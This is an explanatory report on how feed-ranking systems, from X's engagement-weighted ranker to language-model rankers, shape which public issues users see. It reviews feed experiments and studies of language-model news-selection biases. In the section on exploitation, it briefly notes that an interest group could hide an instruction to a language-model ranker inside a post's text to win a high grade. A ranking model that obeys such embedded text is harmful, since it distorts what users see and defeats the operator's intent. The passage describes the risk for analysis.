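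X's filters do act on subject matter, and they can hide a post regardless of its score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law but treats posts from followed accounts differently. So an engagement-ranked feed can include rules about politics, but engineers have to write each rule separately and need a way to recognise the posts it covers.

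### The part that reads the posts

X analyses the content of posts largely through Grox, a separate service that labels posts but doesn't rank them. Grox sorts posts into categories, detects spam and helps enforce X's policies.

In November 2026 X added labels for posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description in the code, the feed ignores predicted replies when it scores a post with the reply label. The public code omits the final switch for this rule, so it may not be active yet. If it is, a language model's judgement can now cancel part of the engagement formula. Suppose a post asks "Should the council close the youth club?" and the user has a 2% chance of replying. At August's ordinary reply weight of 5, the label would lower the post's score by 0.1, which is about three-quarters of the crime clip's whole score. Posts about local politics would rank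 lower if Grox often mistook sincere questions for bait, though no published test shows that it does.

Outsiders cannot easily check this, because X has not released the prompts that Grox uses. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the gaps in the August release, lists both these prompts and Phoenix's trained parameters as missing. Without those parameters, nobody outside X can calculate the probabilities that go into the score, or tell from the public weights alone how much crime or pensions news people see. Musk promised in July that third parties would check the running system against the public code, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports. Such a check would show whether X runs the code it published, but would not by itself measure how the system affects which issues people think important.

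### The same two posts, ranked by instruction

Suppose an operator gives a language model the text of the pensions post, a transcript or description of the clip, and the instruction "Put first what matters most to the public." The model would probably rank the pensions post first, because the plan affects millions of people and the robbery affected a few. If it graded them out of ten, it might give the pensions post 8 and the clip 3 (these grades are also invented). The ranking doesn't depend on the user's 1% chance of copying the clip's link.

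If the instruction were "Put first what people need to know to stay safe tonight", the model would probably rank the clip first. The ranking would change without retraining or any change in users' behaviour. An operator could also write "Show more about pensions" or "Do not let crime exceed a tenth of the feed", neither of which can be expressed as a weight on likes or copied links.

The first instruction leaves open what "matters" means. It could mean the number of people affected, the severity of the harm, how soon a decision is due, or what this particular user can do about it. Language models learn how to interpret such words from large amounts of text, including journalism, and then from ratings of their answers by people or other models. A vague instruction therefore probably brings in priorities that the operator never chose, perhaps including those of newspaper editors. This is an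 inference from how developers train the models, and tests of what the models select are more direct evidence.

Using a language model does not automatically stop posts from being judged in isolation. If the operator has the model grade each post separately, forty robbery clips will get similar grades, just as they do from Phoenix. The model could instead compare posts in pairs, but a pool of 1,000 posts contains 499,500 pairs. It can follow an instruction about each issue's share of the list only when it sees the whole list, and even then it may miscount.

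An operator might use an engagement ranker to cut 1,000 posts to 50 and then have a language model rerank those. If 20 of the 50 are about crime and one is about pensions, the language model can move the pensions post to the top but cannot add a second one. An audit of the reranking alone would show that it favoured pensions, even though the user would still see little about them.

### Language models trained on engagement

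Several companies have gone further than X and built recommenders from models that do understand language. *360Brew* (2025) describes one from LinkedIn, which has 150 billion parameters and receives a member's profile, history and candidate posts or jobs as text, together with a written task. The task is to predict what the member will do, such as which post they will like, and LinkedIn trained the model on records of what members did. The model therefore still ranks by predicted engagement rather than by a judgement of importance, even though its task is written in plain English.

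Google's *PLUM* (2025) takes a Gemini model already trained on ordinary text and trains it further on YouTube data. Each video gets a short code based largely on its content, so similar videos have similar codes. Given a user's history, the model generates the codes of videos the user is likely to watch. The codes let it connect a new video to older ones on the same subject, whereas a system that uses only identifiers has little information about a new video. News about a sudden event might therefore spread sooner, though the paper does not test effects on news or public issues.

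The Chinese video app Kuaishou uses a model that generates a list of several videos at once instead of scoring each one separately. *OneRec* (2025), a paper by Kuaishou's engineers, reports that this raised watch time by 1.6%. Because the choice of one video can depend on the others, the model could learn that a fifth crime clip in a row makes people leave, and then show fewer of them. But Kuaishou tuned the model towards lists that a second model, trained on user behaviour, predicted people would like. If viewers liked watching ten crime clips in a row, this tuning would not lead the model to show fewer.

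These designs show that "uses a language model" is a poor description of how a feed sets priorities. 360Brew processes text but ranks for engagement, and OneRec takes the whole list into account for much the same purpose. A language model instructed to find important news may grade each post separately, without comparing it with the others. To predict which issues a feed will favour, one needs to know what the company trained or instructed the model to prioritise.

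### Errors that everyone shares

The effect of a ranker's errors on the public agenda depends on whether they are the same in everybody's feed. If a ranker shows half of users too little about pensions and the other half too much, the errors cancel in the total, but they add up if it shows everyone too little.

Let each user's feed misstate the share of pensions news by a random error with standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two users. Across n users, the standard deviation of the average error is:

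s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

With a million users and an s of 2 percentage points, the average is typically off by 0.002 points if the errors are unrelated (r = 0). If r is 0.5, the average is typically off by 1.4 points, and adding more users barely reduces the error.

r is probably higher for a language model that applies one instruction to everybody. If the model underrates posts about pensions, it underrates them for both a retired teacher and a student. Phoenix predicts each user's reactions separately, so the teacher's own clicks can correct its mistakes about her. Several companies may also use the same few language models, in which case the same error would appear on several services. But nobody has published a comparison of r for the two methods on the same posts, so this difference remains an inference.

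Engagement rankers can also make the same errors for many users, because the same weights apply to everyone and human habits push many predictions in the same direction. A study described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest, which would favour whichever issue currently makes people angry. A language model's errors, meanwhile, can differ between users. When Threads users write their own instructions to the feed, two people can get opposite results from the same model.

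### Changing the system and paying for it

An operator can adjust either method quickly, but the consequences are hard to foresee in different ways. X raised the "not interested" penalty in at least four steps between August and December. Anyone can calculate exactly how a new weight affects the ranking for a given set of probabilities, but its effect on which issues users see depends on millions of probabilities that only X has. Changing the probabilities themselves requires retraining. Faults can also change a feed unintentionally. In July 2026 X fixed one that may have spread posts from accounts users did not follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026).

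An operator who gives a language model a ranking instruction can state the intended effect on issues directly but cannot calculate how the model will apply it. "Prefer informative posts" could reduce crime clips, favour long posts or drop first-hand accounts of a protest, and the operator would have to test it to find out. If the operator switches to a newer model that interprets "informative" differently, the ranking can change while the instruction stays the same, and a log of changes to the wording would not show it.

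Cost limits how often a company can use a large language model. As an invented example, suppose that a post is 100 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes) and that reading a million tokens costs $0.10. Reading 1,000 candidate posts for one feed then costs one cent, which comes to $5 million a day for 500 million feed requests. Reading 100 million new posts once each and storing the grades would cost $1,000 a day. The first approach costs 5,000 times as much because the model reads the same posts again for every request, so cheaper models would not change the ratio.

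To save money, companies can have a large language model grade each post once and pass the grade to a cheaper ranker, or they can train a small model to imitate the large one, as Pinterest did for search. Both approaches apply a single judgement to every user who might see the post, which makes shared errors more likely. The language model also can't consider the rest of a user's feed, because it grades the post before that feed exists.

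### What people can exploit

People can game an engagement ranker by provoking the actions it rewards. Two days after X's weights came out, *X published the real rules of reach*, an agency's article, advised readers to write posts that people forward, because a copied link carries the largest positive weight. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that X's former head of product said the model's reply predictions drove ragebait until the company reweighted them. This account is useful because it comes from someone who ran the product, but it concerns one platform and does not show which issues gained attention.

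X's design makes some attacks harder. Antipov says that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted, and that it counts for ranking only if that person saw the post in the home feed. If people share a link to a post in a group chat and all report it, their reports should therefore have little effect on its score. The reports could still affect X's moderation systems, which are separate from ranking.

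A language model that judges content can be manipulated in a different way, through the wording of a post, which its author controls. An interest group could describe a minor rule change as a national emergency, add official-sounding statistics or hide an instruction to the ranker in the text. It would not need thousands of accounts or any real public interest. If one phrasing earned a high grade, and the platform stored that grade for all users, the group could reuse the phrasing in every post about its issue. Engagement data offer some protection, because people ignore posts they find dull, but not when the exaggerated version is also what people want to share.

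## What have audits and experiments on algorithmic feeds found?

Algorithmic feeds change what people see and click on. It is much less certain that they change which issues people consider important, because few researchers have studied this. The main exception is a 2023 experiment on X, in which people who turned the algorithm on moved towards Republicans' priorities, while turning it off had no detectable effect.

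Studies of feeds measure exposure (what appears in a feed), attention (what people open, like or reply to), perceived importance (how high people rank an issue) and opinion (what they think about policies, parties and leaders). All the feeds discussed here ranked posts by engagement, popularity or time, so none of the findings is direct evidence about language-model ranking.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

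In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The algorithmic feed, "For you", added posts from strangers and reordered the rest. The chronological feed, "Following", showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Because users could choose their own feed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned Americans who used X at least several times a month to one of the two feeds, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks between July and September. Of the 4,965 people who completed the surveys at the start and end, 76% had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one.

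At the end of the experiment, participants ranked policy areas by priority. The researchers scored how closely each person's priorities matched issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed averaged 42.5 out of 100, and those assigned to stay averaged 37.8. The difference is 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7), so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

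The quartiles of the score fall at zero, one third and two thirds, which suggests that it is the share of a person's three top priorities that are Republican issues. If so, the average would rise by about 4.7 points if one person in seven replaced one of their other priorities with a Republican issue. The rise does not mean that 4.7% of people adopted a Republican agenda.

People who turned the algorithm on also became more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2% versus 19.6%). They became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other party did not change.

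Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who turned it off scored 44.3 on Republican priorities and those who kept it scored 43.3. If anything, turning the feed off raised the score. A small sample cannot explain the lack of a fall, since this group was three times as large as the group that started without the algorithmic feed. The published p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −1 to +3 points for the difference, which excludes a fall of 4.7 points.

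The two results also differ by more than chance would easily produce. If turning the algorithm off undid the effect of turning it on, the second result should have been about −4.7 instead of +0.9. This 5.6-point gap has a standard error of about 2.3, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

Existing users of the algorithm scored 43.3, and new users moved most of the way from 37.8 to that level in seven weeks. This is consistent with the algorithm having an early effect that persists. But participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, and the experiment did not later resurvey those who had turned the algorithm on. T-invariant's *Social Networks* (2026), an article about the study, calls the shift irreversible in its headline, which the data do not establish.

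### What the algorithm put in the feed

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in the algorithmic feed and the first 100 in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues used Llama 3, a language model, to label the posts by political leaning and type of account. The amplification ratios below compare the algorithmic feed with the chronological one.

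| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |
| Any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |

The algorithmic feed showed users 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more posts from activists than the same users' chronological feed. For every five posts from news organisations, users saw about four from activists in the chronological feed and about twelve in the algorithmic feed.

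The shift towards conservative content was smaller. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, probably because 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

The move from news organisations to activists may matter more for the public agenda than the move to the right. A newspaper's account posts about whatever its editors consider news that day, while many activists return to the same few issues. The algorithm therefore gave activists more say, and editors less, over which issues came up, even if nobody at X intended this.

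### Why turning it off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows a user posts by strangers, she follows some of them, and their posts then appear in her chronological feed too. Suppose she follows 100 accounts, 10 of which post mainly about immigration, and the algorithm leads her to follow 10 more like them. Their share of the accounts she follows rises from 10% to 18%, and it stays at 18% when she turns the algorithm off. (These figures are invented.)

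The researchers had lists of followed accounts for 2,387 participants. Of the people who turned the algorithm on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The additional accounts belonged especially to conservative activists. The two groups did not clearly differ in whether they followed news outlets or liberal accounts. The change in follows also affected the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. People who turned the algorithm off mostly kept following the same kinds of account.

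This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The researchers randomised the feed, not the accounts people followed, so they cannot tell whether following activists caused the change in priorities. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm than other users do. In this sample they were slightly older, had more education and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers weighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

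Turning the algorithm off gave people considerably more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, but their priorities did not change. This is also hard to reconcile with a simple link between exposure and priorities. One possible reason is that news outlets cover many issues, so seeing more news doesn't necessarily make any single issue more prominent.

### Was this agenda-setting?

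This may have been agenda-setting, but the experiment cannot settle the question. The researchers labelled posts by political leaning and type of account, not by issue, so they cannot tell whether people who ranked immigration higher had seen more posts about it, which would suggest agenda-setting. Someone who follows conservative activists might instead adopt their general outlook, including their priorities, from posts about the Trump investigations. That would be closer to persuasion. The score also combines several issues, so a change on inflation alone could raise it.

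The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, whereas Democrats' views hardly changed. But Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to compare such groups reliably. The participants were 50 years old on average. All were active users, so the effect on occasional users is probably smaller. About 15% admitted they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

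The 4.7-point result comes from the ranking system X used in 2023. X has since replaced that system, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the new one.

### Why Facebook and Instagram users did not change their minds

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues had earlier reported seemingly opposite results from a much larger collaboration with Meta in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). During the 2020 US election, they switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones.

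The change greatly reduced people's time and activity on the platforms. On both platforms, people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook users also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change over three months in people's positions on issues, hostility towards the other party, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Two related experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess.

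Guess and colleagues only tested turning Meta's algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on X either. T-invariant notes that many people still took the Meta results as evidence that algorithms do not influence political views. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers behind the X experiment, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that earlier participants may already have used the algorithm for years. If its main effect comes from the accounts and habits people pick up early on, removing it for three months would change little.

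The experiments also measured different outcomes. On X, people's priorities and views of current events changed, but their party identification and hostility towards the other side did not, whichever way they switched. Two months of different posts might affect how someone sees a new court case, but probably not their support for a party they have backed for twenty years. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* makes a similar argument about the Meta results, that stable attitudes rarely change measurably when only one source of information changes for a short time. None of the outcomes that Guess and colleagues highlight is a ranking of issues, so their result doesn't show whether people's priorities changed.

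The algorithms also differed. Turning the algorithm off increased political content on Facebook and Instagram, while X showed slightly more political content with the algorithm on. This difference could easily lead the algorithms to have different effects on which issues people consider important.

Experiments in which people quit a platform fit the explanation based on followed accounts, because quitting ends exposure to those accounts as well as to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one study in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, quitting during the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

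A more direct test would turn Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it. Such people are hard to find because the algorithmic feed is the default. A platform could run the test on new members by randomly giving half of them a chronological feed from their first day.

### Whose posts gain from ranking

Twitter's algorithm favoured the right before Elon Musk bought the company. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used this group to compare the reach of politicians' posts with and without ranking. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

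Because Twitter chose the comparison group at random, this is strong evidence about exposure. But Huszár and colleagues did not measure what users thought, and a conservative politician may post about crime, taxes or a local football club, so the study is weak evidence about the public agenda.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and asked for their reactions to individual posts, comparing posts from each person's algorithmic feed with posts from a chronological one. The algorithm amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said such posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them.

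Milli and colleagues measured exposure and opinions about posts and political groups. What people say they want to see is different from what they consider important. Someone tired of posts about a war may want fewer of them but still call the war the world's most serious problem.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared users' feeds with the values they say they hold. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and tradition, and installed an extension that collected both of their feeds. The researchers scored the values expressed in the posts. The accounts people followed mostly matched their values, but the posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with those values.

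Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) attributes this to people engaging more with content they disagree with. The researchers' own article, republished by Stuff, gives a narrower explanation. People like plenty of posts that match their values, but they often reply to posts that don't, and the algorithm learns more from a reply than from a like.

Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media. If a reply counted ten times as much as a like (a hypothetical figure) and all other interactions were likes, replies would account for 42% of the total weight. A user who mostly likes posts about nature but argues with posts about policing could therefore be shown many posts about policing.

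The amplified content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. However, the study was observational, so it cannot show how much of the mismatch comes from replies. X has since changed how it weights replies.

In the article republished by Stuff, the researchers report that X's algorithm was most likely to promote posts that appealed to tradition, obedience to rules or public safety. It was most likely to push down posts that expressed care for others, including distant strangers, or valued reliability or the natural world. If posts about crime mostly appeal to safety and posts about climate change mostly appeal to protecting nature, the algorithm would have made crime more prominent and climate change less so. This would fit the shift in priorities that Gauthier and colleagues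 found a year earlier. But a post about a flood could express concern for safety, nature or the victims, so scores for values are a poor substitute for counting posts by issue.

### What position does by itself

Switching between feeds changes both which posts people see and their order. To isolate the effect of order, Chan, Saha and colleagues showed 585 Americans screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's feed of widely discussed posts (*The Ranking Effect*, 2025). Each screenshot held ten posts, and the researchers put the same ten posts in different orders. For each of three screenshots, participants had two minutes to choose one to three posts they would like to read more about.

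Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of selection by about 40%. For a post with a 30% chance of selection at the top, that would lower the probability by about a third, to 20%. Only 27 of the 585 participants said that position had influenced them.

Participants also rated how personally relevant, trustworthy and well made the posts were, and position made no clear difference to any of these ratings. Similarly, in Bryanov's experiment with Google News pages, where everyone could also see all the headlines, order barely affected which issues people named as important. When people can see every item, position seems to affect what they open more than what they think of it.

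We can't learn much from this about the public agenda. A participant can find a cat video highly relevant without thinking it important to the country, and 40 of the 50 posts in the experiment were images or videos. Some participants were also avoiding the news. Of the 84 who gave their own reasons for skipping a particular post, 24 mentioned being tired of politics. As in Bryanov's experiment, participants could still see posts that were ranked low.

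In an earlier audit, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded the top 100 posts on Reddit's real r/popular feed every two minutes for 11 months and analysed a sample of 10,000 posts. Activity fell sharply below about 80th place, which suggests that posts lose their audience around that point. Posts near the top received comments faster, and posts with twice as many comments had 92% higher odds of staying in the top 50 two minutes later. Comments and rank can each raise the other, so the audit alone cannot show how much of the activity came from a post's position.

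The loop between the two can turn a small advantage into a large one. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, model the effect of position as a constant factor: if two news items are equally appealing, the one a place higher is β times as likely to get the click. With an invented β of 1.2, the first of ten items would get about five times as many clicks as the last:

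1.2^9 ≈ 5.2

Each click then raises the item's popularity and so improves its position for the next reader.

D'Ignazi and colleagues ran an experiment with several hundred people, whose clicks and "highlights" (a stand-in for likes and shares) changed the order in which later participants saw articles. In one version, highlights counted heavily and people on the left, centre and right had largely separate rankings. In the other, highlights had no extra weight and everyone had the same ranking. The first version led people to click on more extreme articles and widened the gap between what the left and the right read. People with extreme views highlight more often, so the articles they chose moved up the list and reached more moderate readers.

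The experiment changed both features at once, and only simulations separate their effects. It measured clicks rather than attitudes, and it compared political positions within a topic, not different topics. Still, the same loop could plausibly favour some issues over others. If people who worry about immigration share articles more often than people who worry about pensions, immigration would rise in everyone's list even if both groups were the same size.

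### Which studies asked what people consider important

| Study | Exposure | Attention | Perceived importance | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Not a highlighted outcome | Yes |
| Huszár and colleagues, Twitter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Milli and colleagues, Twitter, 2023 | Yes | No | No | About posts and political groups |
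| Epstein and colleagues, X, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Values, not views on issues |
| Chan and colleagues, Reddit experiment, 2025 | Set by the researchers | Yes | No | About posts only |
| Chan and colleagues, Reddit audit, 2022–23 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D'Ignazi and colleagues, experimental news site | Set by the ranking | Yes | No | No |

Measurements of exposure or attention cannot replace the measurements of perceived importance missing from the fourth column. A post's position on Reddit affected whether people opened it but not how relevant they found it, and X users who turned the algorithm off saw far more news without changing their priorities. Feezell and Santia's team found effects on perceived importance, but they chose the stories themselves, so they did not test how a platform's algorithm chooses among issues.

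## Which issues, sources and viewpoints do language models favour when they choose?

When given little instruction, the language models researchers have tested tend to pick posts about public affairs over posts about private life. Many also favour some news outlets over others when the articles are nearly identical. It is harder to say whether they favour one political side, because the answer depends on the instruction, the model and the reference agenda.

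Topic bias, source bias and viewpoint bias are separate problems. A digest can give pensions a fair share of its space but take every pensions story from one newspaper. It can also draw on twenty newspapers and quote both sides of the issues it covers, but leave pensions out. One bias can still produce another. Suppose left-leaning users of a network post mostly about politics and right-leaning users mostly about football. A model that picks political posts will then pick more posts from the left, even if it treats the two sides' arguments alike.

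### Ten posts out of a hundred

In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash random lists of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. The models received only the first 200 characters of each post, without the author's name or the number of likes. The makers of all three models have since released newer generations.

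The shortest instruction was "Rank these posts." The other five asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, get likes, shares and comments, inform people, or start a debate. Three models, three platforms and six instructions make 54 combinations, and the researchers ran each one 100 times. (The 540,000 selections they report include every post the models considered. The models picked 54,000.)

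The instruction made the most difference on X, where about 41% of the posts in the pool fell under "news and social concern", a category that covers all public affairs. The table shows that share adjusted by the average changes across the three models.

| Instruction | News and social concern among selected X posts | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Rank these posts" | 77% | 1.86 |
| Interesting to a general audience | 37% | 0.91 |
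| Popular or viral | 32% | 0.78 |
| Likely to get likes, shares and comments | 69% | 1.68 |
| Informative | 60% | 1.46 |
| Likely to start a debate | 83% | 2.01 |

The bare instruction nearly doubled the share of posts about public affairs, although it didn't ask for news. Posts about people's daily lives fell from 29% of the pool to less than 6% of the selection. X's own algorithm raised political content by a ratio of only 1.08 in the 2023 experiment, although the two studies' measures differ. The models also picked more news on Bluesky and Reddit, but news already made up more than three-quarters of the pool there, so its share had less room to rise.

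On X, models selected less than half as much news when asked for popular or viral posts as when asked for posts that would get likes, shares and comments. An operator could easily treat these two requests as equivalent. The models had no engagement data, so their choices reflect what they learned in training about which kinds of post people react to.

Pagan and colleagues present polarisation as their main finding. They scored each post's polarisation from 0 to 1, and the selected posts averaged 0.23 above the pool under the debate instruction, 0.21 under the bare one and 0.15 under the informative one. Across all conditions, selection accounted for an average of 5.5% of the variation in these scores, equivalent to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation between the selected posts and the pool. It accounted for 2.3% of the variation in topic, 1.7% in toxicity and 1.3% in the author's political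 leaning.

Much of the polarisation effect may be topic bias. The researchers used a classifier trained on tweets for both the polarisation scores and the topic labels, so a calm post explaining a pension reform may have scored as polarised because of its subject. The two measures move together. The average polarisation score was 0.45 in the X pool (41% news), 0.80 in the Bluesky pool (76% news) and 0.82 in the Reddit pool (82% news). On X, the debate instruction raised the polarisation score by 0.41 and the share of news by 42 percentage points. The general-audience instruction barely changed either, so the abstract's claim that polarisation rose "across all configurations" is too strong.

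Toxicity depended more clearly on the wording of the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, asking for engagement raised the average toxicity of the selected posts by 0.095, and asking for informative posts lowered it by 0.087. Claude changed the most, from +0.138 with the engagement instruction to −0.103 with the informative one, and GPT-4o Mini changed the least. The engagement instruction also led Claude and Gemini to choose clearly more negative posts. A company that replaced engagement ranking with a language model told to maximise engagement could keep some of the anger in its feed.

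For X, the researchers also compared authors by political leaning. Left-leaning authors wrote 18% of the posts in the pool and 27% of those selected, while the share from right-leaning authors fell from 43% to 39%. Right-leaning authors still wrote more of the selected posts than left-leaning ones, although Pagan and colleagues describe the change as inverting the platform's political composition. Left-leaning authors gained 16.7 percentage points under the debate instruction, 14.4 under the bare one and none under the popular one.

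Part of this gain probably came from topic, because the debate and bare instructions also raised the share of news the most. In a classifier the researchers trained to predict which posts the models would pick, the author's leaning contributed almost nothing compared with polarisation, topic and toxicity. But topic cannot explain the whole effect, because the general-audience instruction slightly lowered the share of news and still cut the share of right-leaning authors by 10.5 points.

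The result for political leaning is also less reliable than one might expect from the number of trials. The X posts came from only 279 people. Two small language models inferred each person's politics from their profile and some of their posts, but assigned no leaning to more than a third of them. More trials would only resample posts by the same 279 people, so a few prolific authors with an unusual style could account for much of the difference.

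### The same story under another name

An outlet's name can influence a model's choice more than the article does. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested twelve mostly small models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Several, including GPT-4.1 Mini, now have successors. The researchers showed the models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. If only the text had mattered, the models would have chosen each outlet about half the time. The larger models chose some outlets far more often than others, and models from different companies ranked the outlets similarly. The smallest models had only weak preferences.

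In a second test, the models chose among real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. The three articles in each set covered the same event, so topic could not affect the choice. The researchers swapped the outlets' names to separate the effect of source from that of viewpoint. Most of the models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When a right-leaning article carried the name of one of those outlets, the models chose it more often, so much of what looked like viewpoint bias was source bias. Khan and colleagues describe the names as adding to a skew against right-leaning articles, which suggests that the text also affected the choices.

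A preference for certain outlets can be reasonable, since newspapers differ in how carefully they check facts and a model asked about journalistic standards may use what it knows about them. The label swaps show the problem with relying on reputation, because a swapped name gives no information about the article. The preferences also depended on how the name was written. Posts in a social feed usually carry handles, and GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service only 53% of the time when it saw the service's X handle, compared with 80% when it saw the full name.

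Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. More specific instructions worked better in a shopping test from the same paper. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Operators who want more variety may therefore get better results by specifying which sources or qualities to include than by forbidding bias. Asking a model which outlets it prefers can't replace testing its choices, because the models' stated rankings often differed from the ones their choices revealed.

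Outlets cover different issues, so a preference for national newspapers could push out issues that only local papers report, though none of this evidence measures topic bias directly.

### Missing people, story leads and celebrity news

Editors also have to choose between stories on the same subject. In *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to act as the assignment editor of a local newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. Each time, a model read 20 fictional reports of missing people and picked the few that most deserved a reporter's time. American newsrooms have long given more attention to missing white women than to other missing people, so the researchers tested whether the models had learned to do the same.

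Seven of the eight models did the opposite and chose people labelled "Black" clearly more often than people labelled "white". GPT-4o chose them about twice as often. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking treated the two groups almost equally. The difference mostly disappeared when the reports used names associated with each group instead of labels, and it returned when they included both. Long and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when trying to train prejudice out of the models, but could not test this. A case's chance of coverage could therefore depend on whether the police report mentions race.

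The models agreed much less about age. Children made up about 75% of the cases chosen by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 25% of those chosen by o3-mini. GPT-4o almost never picked anyone over 65. A newspaper that switched model suppliers could therefore change whose disappearances its readers hear about, even if it kept the same instructions. Long and colleagues tried many versions of the instructions while designing the study and got nearly identical choices. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The researchers did not give the same reports to human editors, so the study cannot show whether people would have chosen better.

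*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) compared people with five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, on a narrow beat, the use of generative AI in newsrooms. OpenAI has since superseded those models. Three of the researchers had found 75 possible leads in 20 articles and rated how newsworthy each was. The best model, o3, found 72 of them and added 7 that the researchers had not listed. GPT-5 found 60 and added 24.

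The models were much better at finding leads than at judging them. Between 72% and 92% of their ratings fell within one point of the average human rating, but that is easy on a five-point scale. Every model's ratings had larger squared errors than if it had simply given every lead the humans' overall average rating. The human raters also agreed poorly with one another, so there was no single human standard for the models to match.

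In a one-week trial, a reporter from the team checked 20 of the 274 leads that o3 had extracted. Three were both good and new to the reporter, a reasonable return for about $0.15 a run. But the model tended to overrate vague descriptions of new technology and underrate projects with practical effects, even though its instructions listed impact as a criterion. If a model labelling content for a whole platform made the same mistake, announcements could get attention that would otherwise go to results.

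A model that checks facts can also make a whole genre less prominent. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, had four models classify articles as real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 labelled genuine entertainment stories fake more often than genuine hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did not show a comparable gap. These four models are more recent than those in the other tests, but newer ones have since been released.

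Rewriting the entertainment stories in a drier style made little difference. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news halved its false alarms, but telling GPT-5.2 the same thing hardly helped.

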